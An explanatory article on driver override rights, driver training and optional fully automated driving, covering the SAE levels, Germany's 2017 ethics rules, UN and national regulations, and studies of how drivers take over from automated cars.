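# Driver training, the right to override automated driving, and whether fully automated driving should stay optional

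## What are the three principles, and where do they come from?

Driving automation uses hardware and software to do some or all of the work of driving a road vehicle, which includes steering, braking, accelerating, and watching and reacting to traffic. It ranges from keeping a car at a steady distance from the one ahead to carrying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Between these extremes, a person and a machine share the work, and somebody has to decide which of them is driving at any given moment.

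In June 2017 a commission of experts working for the German transport ministry published 20 ethical rules for automated driving. Three principles in those rules concern the person who is, or could be, the driver. A driver who remains accountable for the vehicle must be able to override the automated system, people must learn to use the system, and nobody should have to use fully automated driving, which never relies on a person in the vehicle to take over. These principles are hard to understand without a way of describing what the person and the system each do, and engineers have a standard one.

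### One motorway trip at six levels

The scheme comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which people in the field usually call J3016. SAE International is an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) discusses many complaints about the scheme but still describes it as the prevalent one.

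Suppose a woman drives to a city two hours away, first on a few local roads, then on a long stretch of motorway with a traffic jam in the middle, and finally on city streets. On the motorway, her position at each level is as follows.

| Level | What the technology does | Who watches the road | Who must respond when something goes wrong | May she sleep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing sustained, though emergency braking may cut in for a moment | She does | She does | No |
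| 1 | Steers or controls the speed, but not both | She does | She does | No |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | She does | She does | No |
| 3 | Drives, for example in the jam | The system | She does, on request or when the car plainly fails | No |
| 4 | Drives the whole motorway stretch | The system | The system | Yes |
| 5 | Drives from door to door | The system | The system | Yes |

Levels 1 and 2 are both driver assistance, although the standard itself uses that name only for Level 1. Level 2 is easy to misjudge because the car holds its lane and its distance, and the driver may have little to do with their hands and feet. But the system can recognise only some of the objects and events on a road. If it misses a stalled lorry, it may not sound an alarm, and the driver has to brake. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide on the website NewlyPossible.org, gives a simple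 test: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". Under the UN's rules for driver control assistance systems, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, such systems likewise assist the driver and never replace them, so the driver remains responsible for control.

Level 3 is the lowest level at which a system counts as an automated driving system, meaning that it performs the whole driving task while it is active. A Level 3 system does this only inside its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for. If that domain is dense motorway traffic, the person in the driving seat can read a book while the traffic lasts. When the traffic clears, the system issues a takeover request to signal that the person must resume driving, and it keeps driving for at least several seconds while they put the book down.

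During the jam she is a fallback user, who need not watch the road but must be ready to answer such a request. (SAE International writes "request to intervene" and "fallback-ready user".) The standard compares this readiness to hearing a telephone ring without watching it. She must also react without a request if a tyre bursts, because the car's pull is enough to alert her. A sleeping person could not do either. If she fails to respond, some vehicles will brake to a halt in their lane with the hazard lamps on, but this is a last resort and Level 3 does not require it.

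At Level 4 she is a passenger, even in the driving seat. If the system is designed to drive only on motorways, it alerts her before the exit so that she can take over for the city streets. If she sleeps through the alert, the vehicle brings itself to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state, such as on the hard shoulder, for when the trip cannot safely continue. Level 4 differs from Level 3 mainly because the vehicle can do this unaided whenever necessary. Some Level 3 systems can do it too, but only in some circumstances, such as when there is an empty shoulder alongside.

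A May 2026 drafting proposal listed on GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) changes the name of that stopped state from "minimal risk manoeuvre" to "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one part of the new UN regulation on automated driving systems. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the regulation on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It is not yet in force, because governments have six months to object under the notice the United Nations (2026) sent after receiving the text on 28 July.

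A driverless taxi that works in a single city is also Level 4, with a different domain. A Level 5 system can handle any road and any weather that a typically skilled human could, and in a white-out or a flood it pulls over and waits. In the standard, "full" applies only to Level 5. But the German commission concentrated on Levels 4 and 5 together, and neither relies on the person in the vehicle, so "fully automated driving" can reasonably cover both.

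A level of automation describes a feature rather than a whole car, so one vehicle may operate at several levels on a single trip. The level also reflects what the manufacturer intended, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could establish it conclusively. The levels are technical categories, so each country's law determines whether a Level 4 passenger may sleep in the driving seat.

Few people outside the profession seem to have learned any of this. Before the first Level 3 car reached the European market, 92 per cent of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, according to a survey that Kim and colleagues cite. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute has offered the public a shorter scheme with three modes. In assisted driving the driver keeps full responsibility, in automated driving the driver must resume on request, and in autonomous driving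 the vehicle needs no driver.

### Four things a person can do to a car that is driving

In ordinary talk "override", "take over" and "switch off" run together. They are different acts, and so is asking a vehicle to stop.

An override is a human input that takes precedence over what the system is doing, even if the system stays on. For example, when the driver presses the accelerator to pass a lorry with cruise control on, the car speeds up. When she lifts her foot, the cruise control may carry on.

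Deactivation switches the system off, after which a human drives or the vehicle stops. Up to Level 3, the system disengages at once when the person wants it to. At Level 4 or 5, it may delay, and SAE International gives two examples. A car halfway round a tight bend may hand over gradually, as the person's steering shows that she is fully engaged in driving again. A car in a fast convoy with small gaps may leave the convoy before handing over, because a human might not be able to drive safely in it. Some vehicles have no provision for a human driver.

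Level 3 is the only level at which the system issues a takeover request that the person has a duty to answer. A Level 4 system may show a similar dashboard alert before the motorway exit, but nobody's safety depends on whether the person responds.

A passenger who wants to get out of a vehicle without pedals or a steering wheel might request a stop by pulling an emergency lever. The system would then stop the vehicle, on the shoulder if there is one and otherwise in its path, without her ever driving.

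Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who sat on the Commission, argued in the Technical University of Munich interview *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* that humans have a basic right not to be obliged to submit to technology, and that "it must be possible to deactivate automated control". The published rules do not go quite that far. They let a driver who remains accountable overrule the system, and they object to compulsory use. Neither provision requires an off switch in every vehicle, since a person can also refuse automated driving by driving a different car.

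### The Commission and five of its rules

Alexander Dobrindt, then head of Germany's transport ministry (BMVI), appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving in 2016, and it first met on 30 September. Its chairman was Udo Di Fabio, a law professor and former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the commission's report, lists fourteen members with their posts. Several were lawyers, including the criminal-law scholar Eric Hilgendorf and the former federal prosecutor Kay Nehm. Lütge and Matthias Lutz-Bachmann came from philosophy and ethics, Armin Grunwald came from technology assessment, and Henning Kagermann was president of acatech, the German academy of science and engineering. The members also included an executive from Daimler and one from Volkswagen, the presidents of the motoring club ADAC and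 the federation of consumer organisations, and a Catholic auxiliary bishop. Nobody on the list held a post with a group for pedestrians or cyclists, who bear some of the risk of other people's driving.

The members split into five working groups, one of them on the conditions of human-machine interaction. They heard outside experts and went on test drives in experimental vehicles. Dobrindt and Di Fabio presented the report in Berlin on 20 June 2017, according to acatech's *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017). The guidelines were not legally binding. Bird & Bird's *Ethics Committee of German Federal Ministry of Transport and Infrastructure publishes guidance* reports that an amended German Road Traffic Act covering automated driving took effect the next day. Legislators had therefore finished that statute before the report came out. The federal Cabinet then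 adopted an action plan to implement the Commission's results, Traffic Technology Today reported.

The three principles come from five of the 20 rules. The override comes from rule 16, which says people must be able to tell clearly whether a driverless system is in use or whether a driver "retains accountability with the option of overruling the system". When there is a driver, the controls and displays must make it clear at all times whether the driver or the system is responsible, above all for control of the vehicle. The Commission also wanted a stored record of how responsibility was divided, especially at handovers from human to machine, and international standards for the handovers and the logging. The rule mentions overruling as part of its description of driving with an accountable driver, and does not require an override in every vehicle. The first principle is therefore that the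 power to overrule goes with accountability.

Rules 17 and 19 deal with situations in which a human would act too late. Under rule 17, designers of highly automated vehicles must nearly eliminate the need for abrupt handovers to the driver. They must also adapt their systems to how humans communicate, so that humans have to adapt less. Rule 19 requires the vehicle to enter a "safe condition" without human help in an emergency. The Commission thought a common definition of this condition, which closely resembles the minimal risk condition, was desirable. Read literally, rule 19 requires more than Level 3 guarantees, which may reflect the Commission's focus on Levels 4 and 5.

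Under rule 20, the proper use of automated systems should form part of people's general digital education, and driving lessons should teach and test the proper handling of automated driving systems. The rule is compatible with rule 17, because even a well-made interface leaves its user with something to learn, such as where the system stops working. There is still a slight tension between them, since rule 17 puts the burden of adapting on engineers and rule 20 puts it on the public.

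In Rule 6, the Commission says that introducing more highly automated driving systems "may be socially and ethically mandated" if doing so can reduce harm. It also says that legally requiring the use of fully automated transport systems, or making them inescapable in practice, is "ethically questionable if it entails submission to technological imperatives". Quoting only one of these claims misrepresents the Commission's position. The claims are consistent because whether a society should bring the technology onto its roads is a separate question from what it may then require of a particular person. A government might do wrong by keeping a life-saving system off the market and also by forbidding its citizens to drive themselves.

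The second half is weaker than the slogan that nobody may be compelled, because it is conditional and uses the word "questionable" rather than "forbidden". The Commission's reasons, which are based on personal autonomy, are also more open to dispute than the word "principle" suggests. But the second half is broader than the slogan in one way, because practical inescapability doesn't require a statute. If nobody sold cars with steering wheels any more, the objection could apply even while manual driving remained legal.

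### Why the principles need one another

Even if the law guarantees the woman on the motorway an override, to use it well she has to know whether the system is active, what it cannot handle, and whether a tug on the wheel will briefly correct the steering or switch the system off. Otherwise she may intervene when she should not, or fail to act when she should. The international motoring federation FIA made a similar point in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, its response to the new UN rules. It said that showing a vehicle can technically perform a driving task does not ensure that an everyday driver will know how to operate it safely.

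People are free to drive themselves only if they still know how, and the Commission worried that they might forget. Skills such as driving need constant practice, and BMVI describes a point at which they have disappeared and people can no longer act autonomously even if they want to. A country could therefore keep manual driving legal and still lose it over a generation or so, without anyone deciding to give it up. That outcome would closely resemble the practical inescapability in rule 6.

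The dependence also runs the other way, because people who exercise the freedom to drive get practice that helps them respond well to a takeover request. Someone who lets the system drive every motorway mile keeps the right to override it but may slowly lose the skill to use that right well.

All of this assumes a person who is at least sometimes the driver. A driverless taxi has no accountable driver who could hold the right to override, and driving lessons would not help the passenger. She can only choose not to get in or, once inside, request a stop.

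## When must a driver be able to override the system, and how does it work in the car?

In a vehicle with a driver or a fallback user, the law nearly always requires some way for that person to override the system or switch it off, but it seldom requires the car to respond at once to every input. Some rules let the system block steering that would cause a crash, and others let it keep driving until the person is ready to take over. The details depend on an international treaty, national statutes and, most of all, UN technical regulations.

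### What the Vienna Convention requires

Governments concluded the Convention on Road Traffic in Vienna in 1968 to set common traffic rules. Article 8(1) requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, and Article 8(5) requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times. Under Article 13(1), a driver must also have the vehicle under control in all circumstances, so as to take proper care and carry out any necessary manoeuvre. The drafters did not have to consider cars that steer themselves, and when such cars appeared, it was unclear whether a driver who lets the system steer is still in control.

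Article 8(5bis), an amendment in force since March 2016, covers systems that influence how a person drives. It treats such a system as compatible with the driver's duty of control if the system meets the UN's technical regulations for vehicles, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. The override condition applies only to systems that do not meet those regulations, so the article does not create a general right to override. For systems that do meet them, the regulations determine what the driver can do, and they contain exceptions.

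Article 34bis, in force since July 2022, covers systems that do all the driving. Eight governments, including Belgium and Switzerland, set out its wording in the *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020), a document of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts talks on the Convention. Under their text, the requirement to have a driver counts as met "while the vehicle is using an automated driving system" that complies with the technical regulations and with domestic law on its operation. Once a person takes the wheel again, the Convention's ordinary duties apply to them in full. The article applies only in the country whose rules the system meets, so no government has to accept automated driving because its neighbour does.

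According to the explanatory memorandum from the eight governments, Article 34bis does not cover the systems in Article 8(5bis), so driver assistance still needs a driver in control. Article 34bis contains no override condition, but a country may add one through its own law on operation.

### Germany keeps a driver, and Britain creates a user-in-charge

Germany added an override requirement to its Road Traffic Act in 2017. Under Section 1a, the driver must be able to override "highly or fully automated" driving functions manually or deactivate them at any time. The function must also detect when the driver has to take the controls and signal this with enough time to respond, by light, sound, touch or some other means the driver can perceive. The term "fully automated" is misleading here, because these functions still need a driver. Germany passed a separate law in 2021 for vehicles that can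 operate without one.

Whoever activates and uses the function remains the driver under section 1a, even while not steering. Section 1b lets that driver turn away from the traffic and the controls. She must stay alert enough to take over without delay if the system requests it, or if she notices that the conditions for using the function no longer exist. Failing to notice something obvious is no excuse. The Act also requires the vehicle to record the time and place whenever control passes between driver and system, which is close to the record the German ethics commission wanted.

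Section 1a requires that the driver be able to override or deactivate the system "at any time", with no exceptions. But it applies mainly to functions that meet the international rules in force in Germany, and the UN regulation for motorway systems, which came three years later, does make exceptions. During an emergency manoeuvre, the regulation allows a car to delay switching the system off and to block the driver's steering. For a second or two, the driver could then neither override nor deactivate the system, a case the German wording does not address.

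Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", and for most legal purposes stops being the driver, when a feature authorised for use with a user-in-charge is driving and she is in a position to control the vehicle but is not controlling it. She is then immune from offences that arise from the way the vehicle drives, such as speeding. The feature may issue a "transition demand", the Act's term for a takeover request, and must give her enough time to prepare and take control. If she does not take control in that time, she loses the immunity, but the vehicle must still deal with the situation safely.

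The Act's nearest equivalent to an override is the requirement that she be in a position to control the vehicle, which implies working controls within her reach. If she uses them to take control, she becomes the driver again, with a driver's liability. The Act doesn't specify how much force she must apply to the controls, or list cases in which the vehicle need not respond to her input. Ministers and the approval authorities have to settle these matters in the detailed requirements for each kind of feature.

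German law can fault a driver for overlooking an obvious breakdown even if no alert sounded. The British immunity depends on the transition demand, so the user-in-charge has much less reason than a German driver to keep checking the road.

### The UN rules of June 2026

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted rules for automated driving systems in general. There are two closely matching texts because the forum administers two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement through which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States.

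Neither text yet binds a carmaker directly. Regulation 185 cannot enter into force before the objection period ends in late January 2027, and under the United Nations notice, more than a fifth of the treaty's parties could still block it by objecting. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had put entry into force about a month away. The global regulation takes effect only through national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American vehicle-safety regulator, each country in the 1998 agreement should start to incorporate some or all of it, or explain in writing why it cannot.

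Both texts set out a "deactivation procedure", which either the user or the system can start. Before handing over control, the system must assess whether the user is "suitably engaged". The criteria include contact with the steering wheel (GlobalAutoRegs summaries, 2026) and looking at the area relevant to driving (GlobalAutoRegs entry on the final drafting changes). A user who asks to drive may therefore have to wait. The adopted wording is less clear about whether the system must start the procedure every time the user asks, and several governments have already proposed changing it.

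The texts contain few numbers. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, found general qualitative duties but no objective, quantitative performance requirements. For example, the system must immediately tell the user whether an attempt to activate a feature has succeeded. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March 2026 that the two texts rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on safety management, in-service monitoring and a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe). The statement is in the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

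This approach lets one text cover both a family car and a vehicle with unusual controls. It also means that two approved cars could respond differently to the same pull on the wheel, if each manufacturer can defend its choice. While drafting the text, the group considered separate proposals on the "suppression of controls" and on the state of the vehicle's controls. GlobalAutoRegs lists these proposals among the papers on a May 2025 draft.

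### China's mandatory standard

According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide on NewlyPossible.org, China issued a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and will replace a recommended standard from 2024. In January, a Chinese delegate had told a UN working party that the national rules build on the draft global regulation and add more detailed provisions, according to the session report at GlobalAutoRegs.

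China's standard for autonomous vehicles includes a "mandatory deactivation override" and requires safe procedures for starting and ending automated driving, according to The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The ministry said common rules for how humans and machines interact would "prevent risks of misuse or abuse". It had warned carmakers of stricter enforcement after a fatal crash in 2025 involving a Xiaomi car in assisted driving mode, though a different Chinese standard covers that technology.

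In a Level 3 car, the system must monitor whether the fallback user is able to take over. China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026) reports that the car must show clearly when automated driving is ready, active or disengaged, and that it must carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre by itself if the user does not respond to a takeover request. As the two newspapers report it, the official announcement does not specify how much force a driver must apply or which inputs a car may block. "Mandatory override" could therefore still allow a system to pause before it releases control, as in the UN texts.

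### An override under Regulation 157, step by step

The most concrete rules are in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), which governs automated lane keeping systems. These systems keep the car in its lane and control its speed for long periods without further commands, and they have primary control of the vehicle while active. The original regulation allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. Amendments in force since 2023 allow lane changes and speeds of up to 130 km/h.

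Suppose the woman on the motorway is reading while her car creeps through the jam. The system must check that she is in the seat with her belt fastened. It must also treat her as unavailable unless it has detected at least two separate signs that she is available, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or a touch on the controls, within the past 30 seconds. If the signs are missing, it warns her, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it issues a takeover request.

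Now she looks up, notices debris ahead and decides to drive. She has four controls to choose from.

| Control | When the input takes precedence | When it also switches the system off |
|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel | When it exceeds a set force and duration | If she is holding the wheel and the system does not block the input |
| Brake pedal | When she brakes harder than the system does, or holds the car at a standstill | If she is holding the wheel |
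| Accelerator | If the manufacturer allows it, and only while the system can still meet the regulation | If she is holding the wheel and the input overrides the system |
| Off switch | Not applicable | After a deliberate action, such as a long or double press, with the steering in her hands |

The driver must be holding the wheel so that the system doesn't stop steering before she has taken over. If she brakes while holding a book in both hands, the car slows down but the system keeps steering. However, a firm press on either pedal immediately triggers a takeover request, since someone who uses the pedals probably intends to drive.

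The regulation gives no figure in newtons for the steering threshold, but the manufacturer must specify a force and duration that prevent accidental override, such as when a knee knocks the wheel. If the threshold is too low, a driver could end automated driving at 130 km/h just by stretching, and if it is too high, a person with weak arms may be unable to steer around an obstacle. The older UN Regulation 79 on steering equipment instead caps the force needed to override a lane-keeping assistant at 50 newtons, roughly what it takes to hold up a five-kilogram bag.

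Under Regulation 157, the threshold must also vary with how attentive the driver appears to be. The system checks whether the driver is looking mainly at the road ahead or at the mirrors, or has their head turned towards the task of driving. A manufacturer can therefore let a light pull override the system when the driver is watching the traffic, but require a firmer one when the driver is looking at a phone. If the driver responds to a takeover request just by taking hold of the wheel, the system may not switch off until it has confirmed that the driver is attentive.

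A driver's input can itself create danger. Startled by the debris, she might wrench the wheel to the left just as a motorcycle comes past. If the system detects an imminent risk of collision because of her steering, braking or accelerating, the regulation allows it to reduce or suppress the effect of that input. A separate provision lets the system delay deactivation during an emergency manoeuvre until the imminent risk has gone.

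Both provisions permit a system to limit the driver's input but don't require it, so a manufacturer may build a car that the driver can always override. They are also narrow, so a system may not block the driver merely because its own route is smoother. But they depend on what the system detects, which may be wrong. If it mistakes a harmless reflection for a vehicle, it may weaken a sensible swerve, and the regulation doesn't provide a stronger input that would let the driver override it.

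When the system switches off, it must not automatically activate another mode that continuously steers or controls the speed. Otherwise, a driver could think she had full control while an assistance system was still keeping the car in its lane, or rely on one that was off. Emergency braking and similar safety functions stay on.

If she had ignored a takeover request instead, the car would have started a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. In ten seconds, a car covers about 170 metres at 60 km/h and about 360 metres at 130 km/h. She could still have taken over during the manoeuvre, under the same conditions as before.

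### The same pull on the wheel with driver assistance

UN Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems. The car must warn a driver who disengages from the driving task. The text on EUR-Lex allows drivers to disengage only with an automated driving system.

An override is simpler because the driver is supposed to be watching already, so the car does not have to return her attention to driving before her input takes precedence. She can brake, accelerate or steer, and the system does not have to switch off each time. The regulation also allows for a system that temporarily provides only steering or only speed control, which lowers it from Level 2 to Level 1.

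This can confuse someone who uses both kinds of system in one car. On city streets, she nudges the wheel to give a cyclist more room, and the assistance may resume when she relaxes her grip. On the motorway, a similar nudge ends automated driving if it is firm enough and her hands stay on the wheel, leaving her to do all the driving.

Assistance systems are becoming more capable. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed new standards that permit previously restricted features, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). The council, a road-safety group, considers this "Level 2++" technology risky. A driver with less to do may be slower to override the system, although her legal duty to watch the road has not changed.

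### What if she asks to drive and then does not?

If a driver presses the off switch and then turns to calm a child in the back seat, a system that switches off immediately will leave no one driving the car. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway joined ETSC in submitting seven papers on this and related problems to the UN drafting group meeting in Sydney. The summaries on GlobalAutoRegs show a plan for the whole handover under the two 2026 texts.

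For features that rely on a fallback user, the system would begin the deactivation procedure only if it could assess the user as available to drive. The sponsors say the adopted wording could mislead readers into thinking the system must begin the procedure whenever the user asks. They want the system to respond to every request, but the response can be a refusal. A manufacturer could warn the user well ahead, because an early notice to get ready would not count as the start of the procedure.

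Throughout the handover procedure, the vehicle would give more than one type of signal. It would also suspend any film or game that it offers only during automated driving, while music and navigation could continue. Regulation 157 already has a similar rule for on-board screens when a takeover request begins. If the system had started the handover and the driver was slow to engage, the warnings would have to escalate.

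The system would keep the car under safe control throughout, gradually reducing its own steering and braking as the driver took over. For a few seconds, both would be steering. If the car started to behave unsafely, the system could increase its control again or take it back entirely.

The sponsors would also change the test of whether the driver is suitably engaged. They would replace contact with the steering wheel, which is easy to measure but possible while half asleep, with a requirement that she be physically in a position to operate the driving controls. She would also have to respond appropriately to the transfer. Her gaze could move between several relevant areas, as a competent driver's does.

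If the driver did not engage before the available time ran out, the system would have to end the transition procedure and bring the car to a stop in a mitigated risk condition. If she had requested the transition herself, the system could resume automated driving instead. In either case, it would have to tell her promptly that the procedure had ended and why. If there was too little time for a safe transition, the system would skip the procedure and bring the car to a stop in a mitigated risk condition.

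These proposals let the system refuse a direct request from the person in the driving seat. They may be compatible with the ethics commission's first principle, even though they appear to breach it, because the principle ties the power to overrule to accountability, and someone who has not yet begun to drive can't easily be accountable for the car's next few seconds. A harder objection is that the system can make mistakes. A camera that misreads a driver's eyes, perhaps because of sunglasses, could keep an alert person from taking over. Telling her the reason would help her correct the problem, but not if she has only a second to act.

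The proposals are far from becoming law. In November 2026, seven members of the forum, including China, the EU and the United States, asked for authority to prepare amendments to both texts. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, they aim to finish intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029.

### When the machine overrules its driver

Systems also commonly intervene while a human is driving. At 50 km/h a car travels about 14 metres a second, so a driver who takes a second and a half to react covers about 21 metres before the brakes begin to work. Automatic emergency braking, now compulsory in new cars in the EU, can start braking within that distance. It acts against what the driver is doing or failing to do, but under UN Regulation 152 she can interrupt it with a deliberate act, such as flooring the accelerator.

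*Designing a Guardian Angel*, a 2018 paper by Maurer, Erbach and colleagues at Bosch, a Stuttgart media university and Ulm University, goes further. It proposes a car that takes control from a human driver to prevent an imminent accident and gives the driver no way to stop the takeover. They point to Airbus aircraft and to trains, where automation can already override the operator in critical situations. In their view, a car that detects a threat and can avoid it is ethically obliged to intervene.

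They tested the idea on 24 people in a driving simulator built around the cockpit of a BMW. Each participant drove two routes. On one, a police car sped across a junction just as the participant pulled away from the stop line, and the automation braked and steered slightly left to avoid it. On the other, the experimenters asked participants to take a photo and write a message on their phones, so all of them missed a sign. The automation then braked hard and made the turn for them. Half of the participants heard beeps during the interventions, and the other half heard a spoken explanation.

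After the near-collision, 23 of the 24 participants wanted such a system in their own car. The exception was a man in the group that heard beeps, who thought he had been in control and felt accused of a mistake when he heard them. Participants disagreed much more about the automatic turn. Some liked it because they often lose their way, but one disliked the feeling of being in an emergency, and another feared losing driving skills by relying on it. The researchers suggested making the automatic turn optional.

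The spoken explanation made the system more attractive to participants but did not significantly change their reported workload. Eight of the twelve who heard only beeps during the automatic turn disliked them because they could not tell what the car was doing. Almost everybody wanted a warning beforehand, but a guardian angel often cannot give one because it is meant for situations in which there is no time to warn the driver.

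The participants had reason to be pleased, because the automation was right every time. They were also unusually receptive. They came from Bosch and a nearby university, 20 were under 40, and all but one claimed a high or very high affinity for technology. When the researchers asked participants what they would do if the system behaved erratically and they lost trust in it, 14 said they would stop using it, and only two said they would use it again.

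Their answers also changed with the question. When asked in general terms about handing control to the car in critical situations, only eight were in favour. Ten were undecided or said that it would depend on the situation, and six wanted to drive without automation. Maurer and colleagues reasonably treat the gap between eight and 23 as a sign of unsettled opinions, but people may not have simply changed their minds, since someone can welcome one particular rescue and still hesitate to give the car a general power to take control.

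In the video recordings, most participants kept their foot on the accelerator while the car was braking for the police car. During the unexpected turn, people steered against the system and used the pedals. A guardian angel therefore has to suppress the driver's inputs to work. Regulation 157 allows a lane keeping system to do the same, but here the human was driving and was accountable for the car when the intervention began. Afterwards some participants waited, unsure whether they could take back control, and one asked the car for permission to drive. The researchers left the handover back to the driver as an open problem. They also insisted that a guardian angel does not take full responsibility for safe driving, so somebody still has to decide who is responsible for a swerve that the driver did not choose and could not prevent.

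## Should drivers keep the override if their interventions can cause crashes?

An override prevents a crash only if the person who uses it does better over the next few seconds than the system would have. Researchers have spent more than a decade measuring how people take over from automated cars, mostly in simulators and mostly after an alarm. They know much less about drivers who decide for themselves that the system is making a mistake, and those drivers need an override most.

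### When the car asks

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on takeovers. It measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input. Experimenters usually record that input once the driver has turned the wheel more than two degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than 10% of the way down. Putting hands back on the wheel does not count, because drivers do that largely by reflex.

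In a 2019 meta-analysis that the review draws on, Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with individual studies' averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. But 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers averaged only 1.14 seconds, so simulator results may not fully apply to real roads. Takeovers also took longer in heavy traffic in one experiment, where young drivers with nothing else to do needed 2.58 seconds on a quiet road and 3.52 seconds on a crowded one.

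These averages are a poor guide to the slowest drivers, because most people respond quickly and a few take far longer. *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, a literature review by Banks, Shaw and Large, reports times of between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when drivers could take over at their own pace. It also reports that drivers of partly automated cars can need 35 to 40 seconds after a takeover before their steering settles, and a car at motorway speed travels a long way in such times.

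| Interval | Seconds | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Average takeover in real cars | 1.14 | 41 m |
| Average takeover in the meta-analysis | 2.72 | 98 m |
| A round figure for a typical takeover | 3 | 108 m |
| Usual minimum wait before a Regulation 157 car starts to stop by itself | 10 | 361 m |
| Slowest takeover at the driver's own pace | 25.7 | 928 m |
| Time for the steering to settle | 35 to 40 | 1.3 to 1.4 km |

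A car therefore has to request a takeover well before the driver must act. The time budget is the interval between that request and the point where the system reaches its limit. The experiments in the review led to recommended budgets of 5 to 15 seconds, and seven seconds is a common choice. Liang and colleagues subtracted the typical takeover time from each recommendation and found that an average of six seconds remained. Drivers seem to need two or three times as long to understand the situation and steer through it as to make their first input.

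The time budget can be too long. If the takeover request comes very early, the driver sees nothing wrong and may take it for a false alarm. The review describes an inverted U, in which outcomes improve as the budget grows and then get worse, but the pattern is qualitative and nobody has located the peak. One team tested budgets of up to 60 seconds and judged 10 seconds acceptable, while another found that elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

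A driver can take over quickly and still do it badly. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) analysed 466 takeovers from a simulator study in which 57 drivers each did nine. The car was travelling at 100 km/h when it beeped, seven seconds (194 metres) before it would have hit a crash scene, and the driver had to change lanes to get past. The researchers varied the traffic and gave the drivers memory tasks of different difficulty to separate situational awareness from spare capacity. Situational awareness is how well drivers grasp what is happening around them, and spare capacity is what they can handle minus what the situation demands.

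Awareness mainly explained the fast reactions, such as looking back at the road and pressing the button to take control. Spare capacity explained more of the responses that followed. Adding spare capacity to a statistical model that included age, experience and driving style cut the error in predicting takeover time by about 12 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for awareness. Drivers with little spare capacity also braked, steered and accelerated harder. Neither factor improved predictions of how close the car came to a collision.

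So a camera that confirms the driver's eyes are on the road may reveal little about how well she will drive. Her own opinion may not help much either, since the people most satisfied with their takeovers tended to be confident risk-takers who looked only briefly at their mirrors. But participants rated their spare capacity after each takeover, so a driver may have given a low rating because she had just braked violently. They also waited no more than a minute for each takeover request, whereas a driver in an automated car might have been reading for an hour.

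*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) varied the hazard instead. Its 38 drivers, with an average age of 28, faced either a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped or a crashed car that blocked the left lane. Before the request to take over, they were doing nothing, having a conversation or performing a memory task. Drivers who had been doing nothing needed about 15.1 seconds to deal with the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds for the crashed car. Neither the conversation nor the memory task changed these times significantly.

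These times run from the driver's first input until she had passed the hazard or stopped, so they are not reaction times. A longer manoeuvre isn't necessarily worse, since a sensible driver may wait for a person standing in the road. But after a car hands over control, its driver may need to perform well for another 15 seconds or so.

The drivers with nothing else to do reported more mental demand and effort than those with the memory task, and their skin showed more of the brief electrical responses that accompany arousal. Azimi and colleagues suggest that passively watching an automated car is itself demanding. If so, forbidding drivers to read or talk won't necessarily keep them fresh for an emergency.

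### When nobody asked

In all these experiments, the car or the experimenter decided when the human should drive. An override also lets drivers take over without a request to do so. They may do this because the assistance has reached a limit that its designers expect drivers to handle, such as a red light it cannot recognise, or because they want the car to behave differently.

*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes voluntary interventions from necessary ones and reports that most related research on driver-initiated takeovers covers the necessary kind. Yet in one set of recordings from ordinary driving, most takeovers were voluntary adjustments in situations unrelated to traffic. Drivers who made more of these adjustments were also less satisfied with the system.

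Laboratory studies tend to discard takeovers that drivers make without being prompted. In the simulator experiment with 57 drivers, the researchers excluded 16 takeovers because the driver took control before the request or forgot to press the button. This makes sense for measuring responses to a request, but it also removes the unprompted takeovers that an override permits.

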